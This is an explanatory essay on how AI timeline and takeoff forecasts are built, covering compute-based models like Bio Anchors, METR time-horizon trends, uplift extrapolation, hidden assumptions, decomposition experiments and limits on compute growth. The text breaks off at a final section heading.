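# Making hidden assumptions explicit in AI timeline and takeoff forecasts

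## How AI timeline and takeoff forecasts are calculated

A timeline forecast predicts when artificial intelligence will reach a defined level of ability, such as doing all the programming at an AI company. A takeoff forecast predicts how quickly AI will advance from one such level to another, for example from automating coding to outperforming every human expert. Both depend on assumptions about things nobody can observe yet, such as how much computing power developers will have and how much AI will speed up its own development.

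The same evidence can move a timeline forecast and a takeoff forecast by different amounts. In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) took this as strong evidence that AI would soon fully automate AI research. He took it as only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate until it produced superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at virtually all mental work.

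Forecasters estimate dates in three main ways. They compare the computing power available with an estimate of what advanced AI would need, extend a measured trend, or ask people with relevant knowledge. Most published forecasts combine these methods.

### Comparing available compute with a requirement

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on a well-known forecast. Developers raise training compute by spending more, getting more computation per dollar and training for longer.

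Algorithmic progress is the yearly factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If the factor is 3, a result that took nine units of compute two years ago takes one unit today. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference year. If a developer uses ten times as much training compute as in 2020, with methods three times as efficient, its effective compute is thirty times the 2020 level.

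Bio Anchors, the forecast that Ajeya Cotra published in 2020, set growth of this kind against several estimates of what human-level AI would require, most of them based on comparisons with biology such as the computing capacity of the human brain. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the date follows from one division:

years to arrival = gap in orders of magnitude ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

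An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the number of orders of magnitude developers gain in a year is log₁₀ of the factor by which effective compute grows that year. According to Astral Codex Ten, Bio Anchors had to cover twelve orders of magnitude. The early forecasters expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year. The growth is 10.7 times a year according to figures from the research group Epoch, which are based on what happened between 2020 and 2025 and what companies planned next.

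- At 3.6 times a year: 12 ÷ 0.556 = about 21.6 years.
- At 10.7 times a year: 12 ÷ 1.029 = about 11.7 years.

The number 3.6 appears twice in these figures with different meanings. Epoch's 3.6 covers only training compute, and multiplying it by 3.0 for algorithmic progress gives 10.7 (with some rounding). The early forecasters' 3.6 already included algorithmic progress.

The two answers differ by ten years, entirely because of the growth rate. An error in the requirement would change the date less. If the true requirement were ten times higher, arrival would be 1.8 years later at the slower rate and just under a year later at the faster one. This example illustrates the arithmetic but does not reproduce Cotra's date, because Bio Anchors spread its requirement over a very wide range and centred its forecast on the 2050s.

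The formula takes several things for granted:

- **A known requirement.** Nobody has trained the system in question, so its requirement is a guess. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the link between effective compute and the share of real tasks that AI can automate is one of two key uncertainties.
- **Steady growth.** One factor has to hold for the whole wait.
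- **Enough data.** Extra compute is of use only if developers have suitable material to train on.
- **No feedback from AI to research.** AI that helps researchers would raise the growth factor before the gap closes.
- **No delay between building a system and using it.** The formula dates the end of a training run, and effects on the economy may come years later.

The same division gives a takeoff forecast when the gap is between two levels of AI capability. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) extended Bio Anchors into a takeoff model in which AI does a growing share of the research. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do 20% of them, a gap of four orders of magnitude. He thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year over that gap, and could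 grow a hundredfold a year. Closing the gap would take 5.7 years at fivefold annual growth and two years at hundredfold growth.

### Extending a measured trend

A forecaster who distrusts guesses about requirements can start from what AI systems do now and how fast they are improving. The usual measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, where length is how long the task takes skilled people. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced it in 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

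METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Where it has no reliable timings it uses estimates. An AI agent then tries every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

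chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the value of *t* at which the chance of success is one half. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

An AI with a two-hour time horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Their chance of success varies among tasks of the same length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the job, like a freelancer in the first week, who takes longer than a colleague who knows the code.

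The doubling time is how long the horizon takes to double. To get a date, a forecaster chooses a target horizon, counts the doublings between the present one and the target, and multiplies by the doubling time. METR (2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. Suppose the target is 160 hours, or four working weeks. That is 30 times as long, which takes 4.9 doublings. The wait then depends on which years the forecaster uses to fit the trend:

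| Models used for the trend | METR's doubling time | Growth per year | Wait for 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× | 2.6 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7× | 1.8 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17× | 1.2 years |

So far, the faster rates have been more accurate. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to a news report on it, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

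METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 set and estimated the rest. It later warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on those tasks. The newer set has longer tasks, but its human times are also mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error in the horizons matters less for a forecast than an error in the doubling time, because a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current pace, whereas an error in the doubling time changes the entire forecast wait proportionally.

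It is harder to predict whether the trend will keep its shape. METR found that constant doubling fitted the models of 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. But multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

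The forecast date also depends on the choice of target. AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, came with a forecast of when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that matches the company's best engineer at any coding task while being much faster and cheaper. One of the two methods in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* extends METR's trend, which requires estimating how long a horizon such a coder would have. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, cut his estimate of the 80% horizon needed for a similar milestone from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. With his doubling time of four months and plain exponential growth, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

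Test results may also overstate how well models do real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. If a ratio of 33 stayed fixed, performance on real work would trail the chart by five doublings, or about a year and a half. Naam finds that the gap is growing, in which case horizons also take longer to double in real work and the delay is not constant.

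Forecasters can also extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up a given kind of work. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, now prefers this to extrapolating time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give a version with three inputs. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2026 that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that full automation of coding corresponded to a speed-up of 20. The excess has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast is May 2028. The method appeals to these forecasters because they are much less uncertain about the uplift that corresponds to automated coding than about the time horizon that does. Its weakness is the starting value, which is based partly on surveys of AI company employees, who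 probably overrate the help they get.

### Asking experts and forecasters

The remaining approach is to ask people for their forecasts. Online forecasting platforms and surveys of AI researchers collect dates from many people and report the median across all responses, and individual specialists publish their own forecasts. A forecaster usually gives a median, the date they think is as likely to be too early as too late, and percentiles on either side.

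Cotra did this in January 2026 for the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year, and explained her steps in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Extrapolating the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours. Because growth might have sped up recently, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. By early March, METR had put a new model at about 12 hours, more than double the record at the time of her forecast, and she judged her numbers much too conservative. The time horizon of a working week that Faisal reported in November is close to her 80th percentile, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

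She extrapolated a trend and then adjusted the result, as experts often do when they forecast. People asked for a forecast can allow for things no model contains, but most report a date without the steps behind it, so nobody else can tell which assumption to check. Forecasters also defer to one another. In its April 2026 update, the AI Futures Project gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who expected automated AI research soon. It reasoned that if nobody at those companies thought automated coding was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it.

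Elaborate models also depend on judgement for their inputs. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025 and updated since, predicts when AI will automate coding and how fast it will then progress to superintelligence. Each author chooses his own input values. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030, with a one-in-ten chance in Lifland's forecast that it would come after October 2070. Less than three months later, after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all its authors expected a more demanding milestone, AI that could replace the best human AI researchers, to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

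## What makes an assumption hidden

A forecast date can be wrong because one of the numbers was off, the model left something out, or the world changed in a way the forecaster had chosen not to consider. Each of these errors comes from a different kind of assumption.

A parameter assumption is a value given to a quantity in the model, such as the 3.6-fold yearly growth in effective compute that the early forecasters expected. Anyone who doubts that figure can substitute another and redo the division.

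A structural assumption is a choice about which quantities a model contains and what equations link them. Bio Anchors had no quantity for AI's help with AI research. Davidson added one in 2023, and the median date moved from 2053 to 2043, as Scott Alexander recounts on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Steady growth is also a structural assumption. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research thought Bio Anchors was overconfident because it gave single fixed values to quantities like the rate at which compute gets cheaper.

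A conditioning assumption is something taken as given from outside the model, such as an oil price path or the absence of a government slowdown. As Alexander explained in *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, asked Cotra for a report on when human-level AI would arrive. Her model gave the chance that some AI project could afford enough compute by a given year, provided that algorithms, spending and prices kept to a "business-as-usual" trajectory. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy quotes that condition in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* because critics had overlooked it.

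An assumption's kind depends on the model. If a forecaster takes it for granted that the government won't slow AI development, that is a conditioning assumption. If the model instead includes a yearly probability of a slowdown, that probability is a parameter assumption. Economists separate these kinds when they study their own forecasting errors. *The Decomposition of Forecasting Error* separates the part of a macroeconomic model's error due to its structural equations from the part due to forecasters' wrong guesses about outside variables, since a wrong guess about the oil price, for example, is no reason to rewrite the equations.

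### Four ways of being hidden

Sometimes an assumption is hidden because nobody writes it down. Cotra and Davidson, for example, both left out the growing length of training runs. Sometimes the forecaster states an assumption but never tests it, as when Cotra gave a rate of algorithmic progress and added that she had done very little research on it. An assumption can also be stated while its consequences go unnoticed, as with the growth curve in AI 2027's timelines forecast, on which time horizons become infinite at a finite date. Finally, the people involved in a forecast may interpret it differently. Cotra read the probabilities from Bio Anchors as a rough central estimate, some of her technical advisers were fairly confident that they were too low, and Karnofsky used the results as a soft upper bound on how long AI would take.

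Listing a forecast's assumptions exposes only the ones that were left unstated. A value that is stated but untested also needs supporting evidence. Running the model with other inputs reveals consequences that nobody had noticed. If the authors understand the output differently, they can find this out by each writing down separately what it means.

People often leave an assumption unstated because they have forgotten it. Arbital, a reference site on mathematics and AI, describes this in its entry on "ephemeral premises". Someone rejects a claim for some reason, forgets the reason a day later, but keeps relying on it. The entry recommends writing the reason down.

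### Moore's law and the meteor

A forecast makes more assumptions than anyone can list, so a forecaster needs a rule for which ones to leave out. A dispute about Bio Anchors is a good test of such a rule, because the two sides disagreed about whether one assumption was the whole model or barely worth mentioning.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but forecasters use the name loosely for the steady fall in the price of computing. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's whole model amounted to little more than the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If it does, developers will eventually be able to afford even an extremely wasteful route to AI, such as simulating hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Alexander replied that this was one background condition among many, like the absence of a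 meteor strike, and that a model can assume such conditions and still be useful for calculating a date.

Alexander is right that the model was more than a wrapper. Cotra's and Davidson's figures for the price of compute were close to what Epoch later measured, yet the early inputs give a wait of 21.6 years and Epoch's give 11.7. Moore's law has about the same effect in both calculations, so it cannot explain the ten-year difference.

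The meteor is a poor comparison, though. Suppose a forecaster gives the chance that AI arrives by some year, on condition that something holds. Allowing for the possibility that it fails lowers that chance by

chance that the condition fails × (chance of arrival if it holds − chance of arrival if it fails)

Nostalgebraist calculated from Cotra's report that the chance of transformative AI by 2100 was 78% with the improvement in computers she projected and 34% with better algorithms alone, a difference of 44 percentage points. Someone who in 2020 saw a one-in-four chance that hardware would stop improving immediately should have lowered the forecast by 11 points. A slowdown starting in 2040 would require a smaller reduction. A meteor that ended civilisation would remove all 78 points, but the chance of one arriving this century is far below one in a thousand, so the correction is less than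 a tenth of a point.

A workable rule is to list a condition if an informed critic could think it likely enough to fail that the headline probability would change by at least one percentage point. The rule uses a critic's estimate because the author may be overconfident about the condition. Under this rule, a forecast made in 2020 needed to list the assumption that Moore's law would continue, but not the assumption that no meteor would strike. A forecast made in 2026 needs to list the assumption that governments won't slow AI development.

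Alexander adds that AI now seems on track to arrive before Moore's law ends, so the condition hardly mattered. But a reader in 2020 could not have known that, and the rule has to rely on what people know when they publish. The rule's answer also depends on the question, since a halt in hardware progress that would matter a great deal by 2100 might barely change a five-year forecast.

### The argument for writing assumptions down

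Keeping such a list takes work, and the case that it makes forecasts more accurate depends on four premises. Each can be tested.

1. **Forecast errors come mostly from assumptions and not from arithmetic.** To test this, put better inputs into the old model. John Crox did so in 2025, using Epoch's figures in Davidson's model, and the date came out as 2030 instead of 2043. Nobody can yet compare 2030 with the true date. What Crox explained is why the old forecast differs from newer ones.
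2. **People are more likely to check an assumption that someone has written down.** The test is to count how often critics take up stated and unstated assumptions. In Alexander's account of the early criticism, Nostalgebraist quotes Cotra's own admission about algorithmic progress, and nobody brings up the missing run length. One forecast is a very small sample.
3. **Checking finds errors before the outcome is known.** Nostalgebraist and Hobbhahn both questioned the algorithmic estimate years before Alexander's retrospective. But Nostalgebraist did so almost as an aside, while insisting that Moore's law was the real weakness. A critic who doubts several inputs will sometimes be right by luck, so a fair test has to count false alarms as well.
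4. **Forecasters then revise in the right direction.** Here the comparison should be with forecasters who published no assumptions, since they may have moved the same way. Cotra had brought her own median forward to 2040 by 2022, which looks right so far. She put the change down largely to further thinking and conversation, and it is hard to tell whether criticism of a written assumption had anything to do with it.

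### Does splitting an estimate improve it?

Writing out assumptions usually means splitting one estimate into several. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, warns that this can bias the answer, an error he calls the multiple stage fallacy. His example is the election forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver reasoned that Trump had to pass six stages, with at best a 50% chance at each. Six 50% chances multiply to about 1.6%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. A 50% chance at each of the remaining two would have given him a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

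Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes several problems with forecasting an event by multiplying the probabilities of the stages leading to it. Forecasters should estimate each stage's probability assuming that every earlier stage has happened, but people adjust much less when they imagine those successes than when they watch them happen. Some stages also turn out to be unnecessary. Trump won enough delegates to avoid the convention fight that Nate Silver had listed as the sixth stage in his forecast of the 2016 Republican nomination. People also favour middling probabilities, so a sceptic can push the estimate for almost anything towards zero by adding stages. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should reason this way at all.

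That goes too far. Multiplying the stages is correct if each probability takes the earlier stages as given, and Silver's critics could say where he went wrong only because he had published his stages and not just the final 2%. The warning still applies to the four premises above, because if each has an 80% chance, the product is only 41%. But a list can be useful even if the last premise fails, because a reader can change a stated value that the forecaster never revisits.

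Timeline forecasts more often multiply quantities than probabilities, and researchers have tested this kind of estimate in experiments. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, randomly divided 151 students into two groups. One group answered up to five questions directly, such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. The other estimated the parts needed to calculate each answer, such as the population, the average family size and the share of families with cameras. The researchers scored each answer by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller, so a perfect answer scored 1 and an answer wrong by a factor of ten scored 10.

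Estimating in parts did significantly better than estimating directly in nine of 13 comparisons and worse in only one. It helped most where the students knew least. In one round, the researchers asked 50 students from two classes how many postcards schoolchildren had sent in for a radio station's contest. Students who answered directly were typically wrong by a factor of 831, while those who estimated in parts were typically wrong by a factor of 148. For the number of families in the country, the typical error was a factor of 1.3 with either method.

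A larger experiment found cases in which splitting did harm. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, put ten questions to 280 people. Splitting helped with five of the six quantities that had at least seven digits, and made the answers worse for three of the four small ones. These are some of their results:

| Quantity | True value | Typical error, direct | Typical error, in parts |
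|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93× | 1.9× |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 4.2 billion | 46× | 6.9× |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8× | 11× |
| US bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10× | 20× |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 2,800 | 4.9× | 47× |

Whether splitting helps also depends on how well people can estimate the parts. With the Argentine immigrants, people disagreed about each part as much as about the total, so splitting gave them more chances to go wrong. Even their median guess at the US population was off by a factor of about two. Errors in the same direction also multiply, so two parts that are each 20% too high make the answer 44% too high. MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, advises splitting only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently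 than the whole, and combining several different splits where possible.

AI forecasts only partly meet these conditions. Forecasters have decades of data on the price of computing, so it is easier to estimate than the arrival of AI. The compute needed for human-level AI is arguably no easier to estimate than the date itself. Cotra combined several estimates of that requirement, but the slow growth in effective compute affected all of them. Alexander notes that the smaller errors in Bio Anchors were in the same direction as the large one, which is when multiplying the estimates compounds error the most.

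The experiments also differ from AI forecasting in that the questions had known answers and the researchers had chosen the parts, whereas AI forecasters always do their own splitting. In a comparison by Armstrong and colleagues, 11 students who did their own splitting did somewhat worse than 11 others who got a ready-made version, though the groups were too small for the difference to mean much.

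### False precision and adjusted inputs

Stating a forecast's values explicitly can make guesses look like measurements. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects that the published probability distribution, with its median of about 2052, leaves out much of the uncertainty in the model's parameters. Including that uncertainty would make the distribution much wider, perhaps so wide that the model should hardly narrow anyone's views. The comment grants that Cotra's own claims were modest and that other people read too much into the result.

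Splitting an estimate into parts seems to make estimators less confident. In MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment, people who answered directly expected 38.9% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, and 10.9% did. Those who worked in parts expected 32.6%, and 9.0% did. Both groups were badly overconfident, the second slightly less so. But the objection is mainly about readers, and the experiment did not measure how confident they become when they see the numbers laid out. A forecaster can partly answer the objection by publishing a range for each input and using those ranges to calculate a range for the forecast date.

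A more awkward objection is that forecasters may adjust their inputs until the answer seems respectable. Yudkowsky noted that Bio Anchors had put AI thirty years away, as every AI forecast does according to an old joke, and wondered which "tunable underdetermined parameters" had produced the figure. A commenter on Alexander's retrospective similarly suggested that if Cotra had got algorithmic progress right, she might have changed another input to keep the date sounding reasonable. The commenter meant unconscious pressure, not deliberate deception. Alexander replied that Cotra had had almost no published research on algorithmic progress to choose from. The commenter pointed out that she later shortened her forecast through about five other changes, so she could have adjusted other inputs.

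Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky that the same analysis had led him to a median 40 years away and several people he knew to 15 years or less. This counts against the idea that the model always gives thirty years. But readers could reach very different dates from it, so what they already believed could have heavily influenced their answers.

A published list of assumptions includes the values an author kept but not the ones the author tried and dropped. To rule out undisclosed adjustments, a forecaster would have to fix the inputs before calculating the date, or publish every earlier version of them along with the date it gave.

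## Assumptions about computing power

A single growth rate for training compute combines several quantities, and each can change for its own reasons. For one model:

training compute = spending on chips × operations per second per dollar × share of the chips used × length of the run

Spending here means the value of the chips a company has, so a longer run performs more operations for the same spending. Some forecasters use the cost of the run instead. That cost already reflects how many chips the developer used and for how long, so multiplying it by the share of chips used and the length of the run would count both twice.

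The main forecasts modelled different parts of this product. Bio Anchors and Davidson's model covered only spending and the price of an operation, and John Crox's update added run length, as Astral Codex Ten explains. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* projects investment separately from the cost and availability of compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) start from OpenAI's spending on all its research compute and assume that training keeps a constant share, which they set at a tenth in one variant. Outsiders rarely know the true share, which is one reason Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a breakdown of the company's compute use.

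The length of training runs is one example of why the factors behind growth in computing power matter. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If that growth continued on top of the early forecasters' 3.6-fold annual growth, the wait in the Bio Anchors example would fall from 21.6 years to 17.1. But by the end of those 17.1 years, a training run that took one month in 2020 would take about 26 years.

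Long before that, a developer would do better to wait. Someone who wants a model ready by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start later with better chips and methods. Epoch puts the yearly gains at about 3-fold for algorithms and 1.35-fold for hardware. If a run keeps the chips and methods it began with, the best length is

1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

On current trends, Epoch expects leading developers to reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Seven years of 1.4-fold annual growth multiply run length by about ten in total, which shortens the wait in the example by 1.8 years rather than 4.5.

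The limit on the length of training runs also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the best length is under six months, and developers may have reached it already. Growth in training compute would then slow unless they used more chips in each run.

### Whether past growth can continue

Forecasters who extend the compute trend have a long record on their side. Training compute for AI models of all kinds has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, by Epoch AI's count. These are more recent growth rates from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which the group updated in November:

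| Quantity | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5× |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× |

Multiplying the growth factors for cost and performance per dollar gives 5.2, close to the measured growth in training compute. Most of the increase has therefore come from bigger budgets. Chip sales grew much faster in 2023, about sixfold.

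If a training run's compute grows fivefold a year while the total computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of new chips doubles every year. This can continue for a while because the leading developers started with a small share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If two companies with 20% quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, they will have about 80% within five years. To keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps a trillion dollars. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

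Money has been less of an obstacle so far. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt to that programme and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Much of the borrowing depended on larger companies sharing the risk. The chip company Broadcom promised to cover losses on $30 billion of it, most of which pays 5.75% interest. Lenders wanted 8.5% on $4.5 billion without that protection. One such deal is weak evidence that investors would lend ten times as much. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year.

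Power and construction take longer to arrange. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. It has forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12, capacity growth would slow from threefold to 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Its paper *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that each further tenfold increase in compute will take longer to plan and build. It also predicts that investors will commit money in smaller steps, checking the returns before they add more.

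Epoch AI's earlier study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that chip production would allow a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of the decade, with a range from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. The largest run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶. At fivefold growth a year, a developer would get from there to the bottom of the range in 3.3 years and to the top in 5.7. The fiftyfold uncertainty about chip supply thus moves the date when chips run short by only 2.4 years.

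### What a slowdown would do to forecasts

Whitfill and colleagues worked out how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizons. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute, and each improvement can make the next one harder to find. After a while this gives

growth of time horizon = *e* × (growth of training compute + *r* × growth of experimental compute)

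The growth rates are logarithmic. The number *e* is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. The number *r* measures how strongly algorithmic progress responds to experimental compute. If training compute and experimental compute both grow half as fast, the horizon grows half as fast.

They checked whether *e* is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers trained every size with much the same methods. A single slope fitted fairly well, although the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models. They put *e* at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8. A forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, got a factor of five by comparing models from different years. Newer models also have better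 algorithms, so some of that fivefold increase comes from algorithms rather than compute.

Whitfill and colleagues then applied OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it arrives seven years later than on the simple trend. Diminishing returns to compute make the delays longer, so that even a one-week horizon at 50% success arrives seven years late, compared with two in the main version.

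These dates already look much too late. The best models have reached a horizon of about a working week, and at a doubling time of 3.6 months they will reach one month in mid-2027, before the assumed slowdown begins. The model's fixed link between compute and horizons also fits recent progress poorly. Under that link, cutting the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 would require compute growth to rise from, for example, fourfold a year to about fifteenfold. Compute growth has not risen nearly that much, so something else has sped up progress. The paper stated that its model assumes research is limited by compute, not by human or AI labour, and would stop applying if AI could accelerate progress without more chips.

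Companies could also deliberately slow AI progress by changing how they use their existing chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose moving compute from research on more capable AI to safety research and serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year.

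### When outside estimates are wrong

Forecasts of this kind often use compute estimates for models whose developers keep the true figures secret. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. That is less than a fifth of Epoch's figure for Grok 4. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high and that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capability, although compute was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

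"Most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more, as the forecaster Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a comment under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion thread about the disclosure. He also revised his own estimate for the Claude Opus 4 series, and his changes show how outsiders arrive at such numbers. He infers a model's size from what Anthropic charges for it, using guesses about profit margins and how efficiently the chips run. A standard rule then gives the compute as six operations for each active parameter (an adjustable number the model uses at each step) and each token, or fragment of text, in the training data:

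| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Operations, by the standard rule | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.7 × 10²⁶ |

He assumes that developers train larger models on more text, so compute rises with the square of model size. Modest errors in the inputs therefore produced a fourfold error in the result. The new numbers are still guesses, which he chose to fit what Anthropic had disclosed.

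If outsiders overestimate the computing power used for every model by the same factor, their estimate of the growth rate will still be correct. It will be wrong if the error changes over time, which is plausible because companies have become more secretive. Epoch warned in May 2026 that it had limited data on closed models released after early 2025.

The effect on a fitted model is easy to calculate. Whitfill and colleagues obtain algorithmic progress as a remainder:

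growth of algorithms = growth of time horizon ÷ *e* − growth of training compute

Their estimate is about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9-fold to 37-fold. If time horizons double every seven months and *e* is 0.454, their own value, effective compute must have grown 13.7-fold a year. If outsiders think training compute grew fourfold a year for three years, or 64-fold in all, but overestimated the last model's compute by a factor of four, true growth was 16-fold, or 2.5-fold a year.

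| | As estimated | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in training compute | 4.0× | 2.5× |
| Yearly algorithmic progress | 3.4× | 5.4× |
| Share of progress due to training compute | 53% | 35% |
| Doubling time of the horizon if training compute stops growing | 15 months | 11 months |

One wrong estimate at the end of the series is enough to make algorithms, rather than compute, look like the main cause of progress. In November, Epoch's trends page described AI progress as "dominated by scale", and a month later Kaplan credited algorithms. An error of this size could explain much of that disagreement.

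The last row assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate when training compute stops growing. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress would fade if experimental compute stopped growing as well. Correcting the figures for individual models would make experiments look more productive, but a slowdown in all research compute would slow progress as much as before. Kaplan's disclosure is therefore not enough to show that a chip shortage would matter less. His colleague Sam McCandlish expects that as AI does more of the research on algorithms, progress may accelerate without much larger training runs, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

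### Why one number for training compute fits less well

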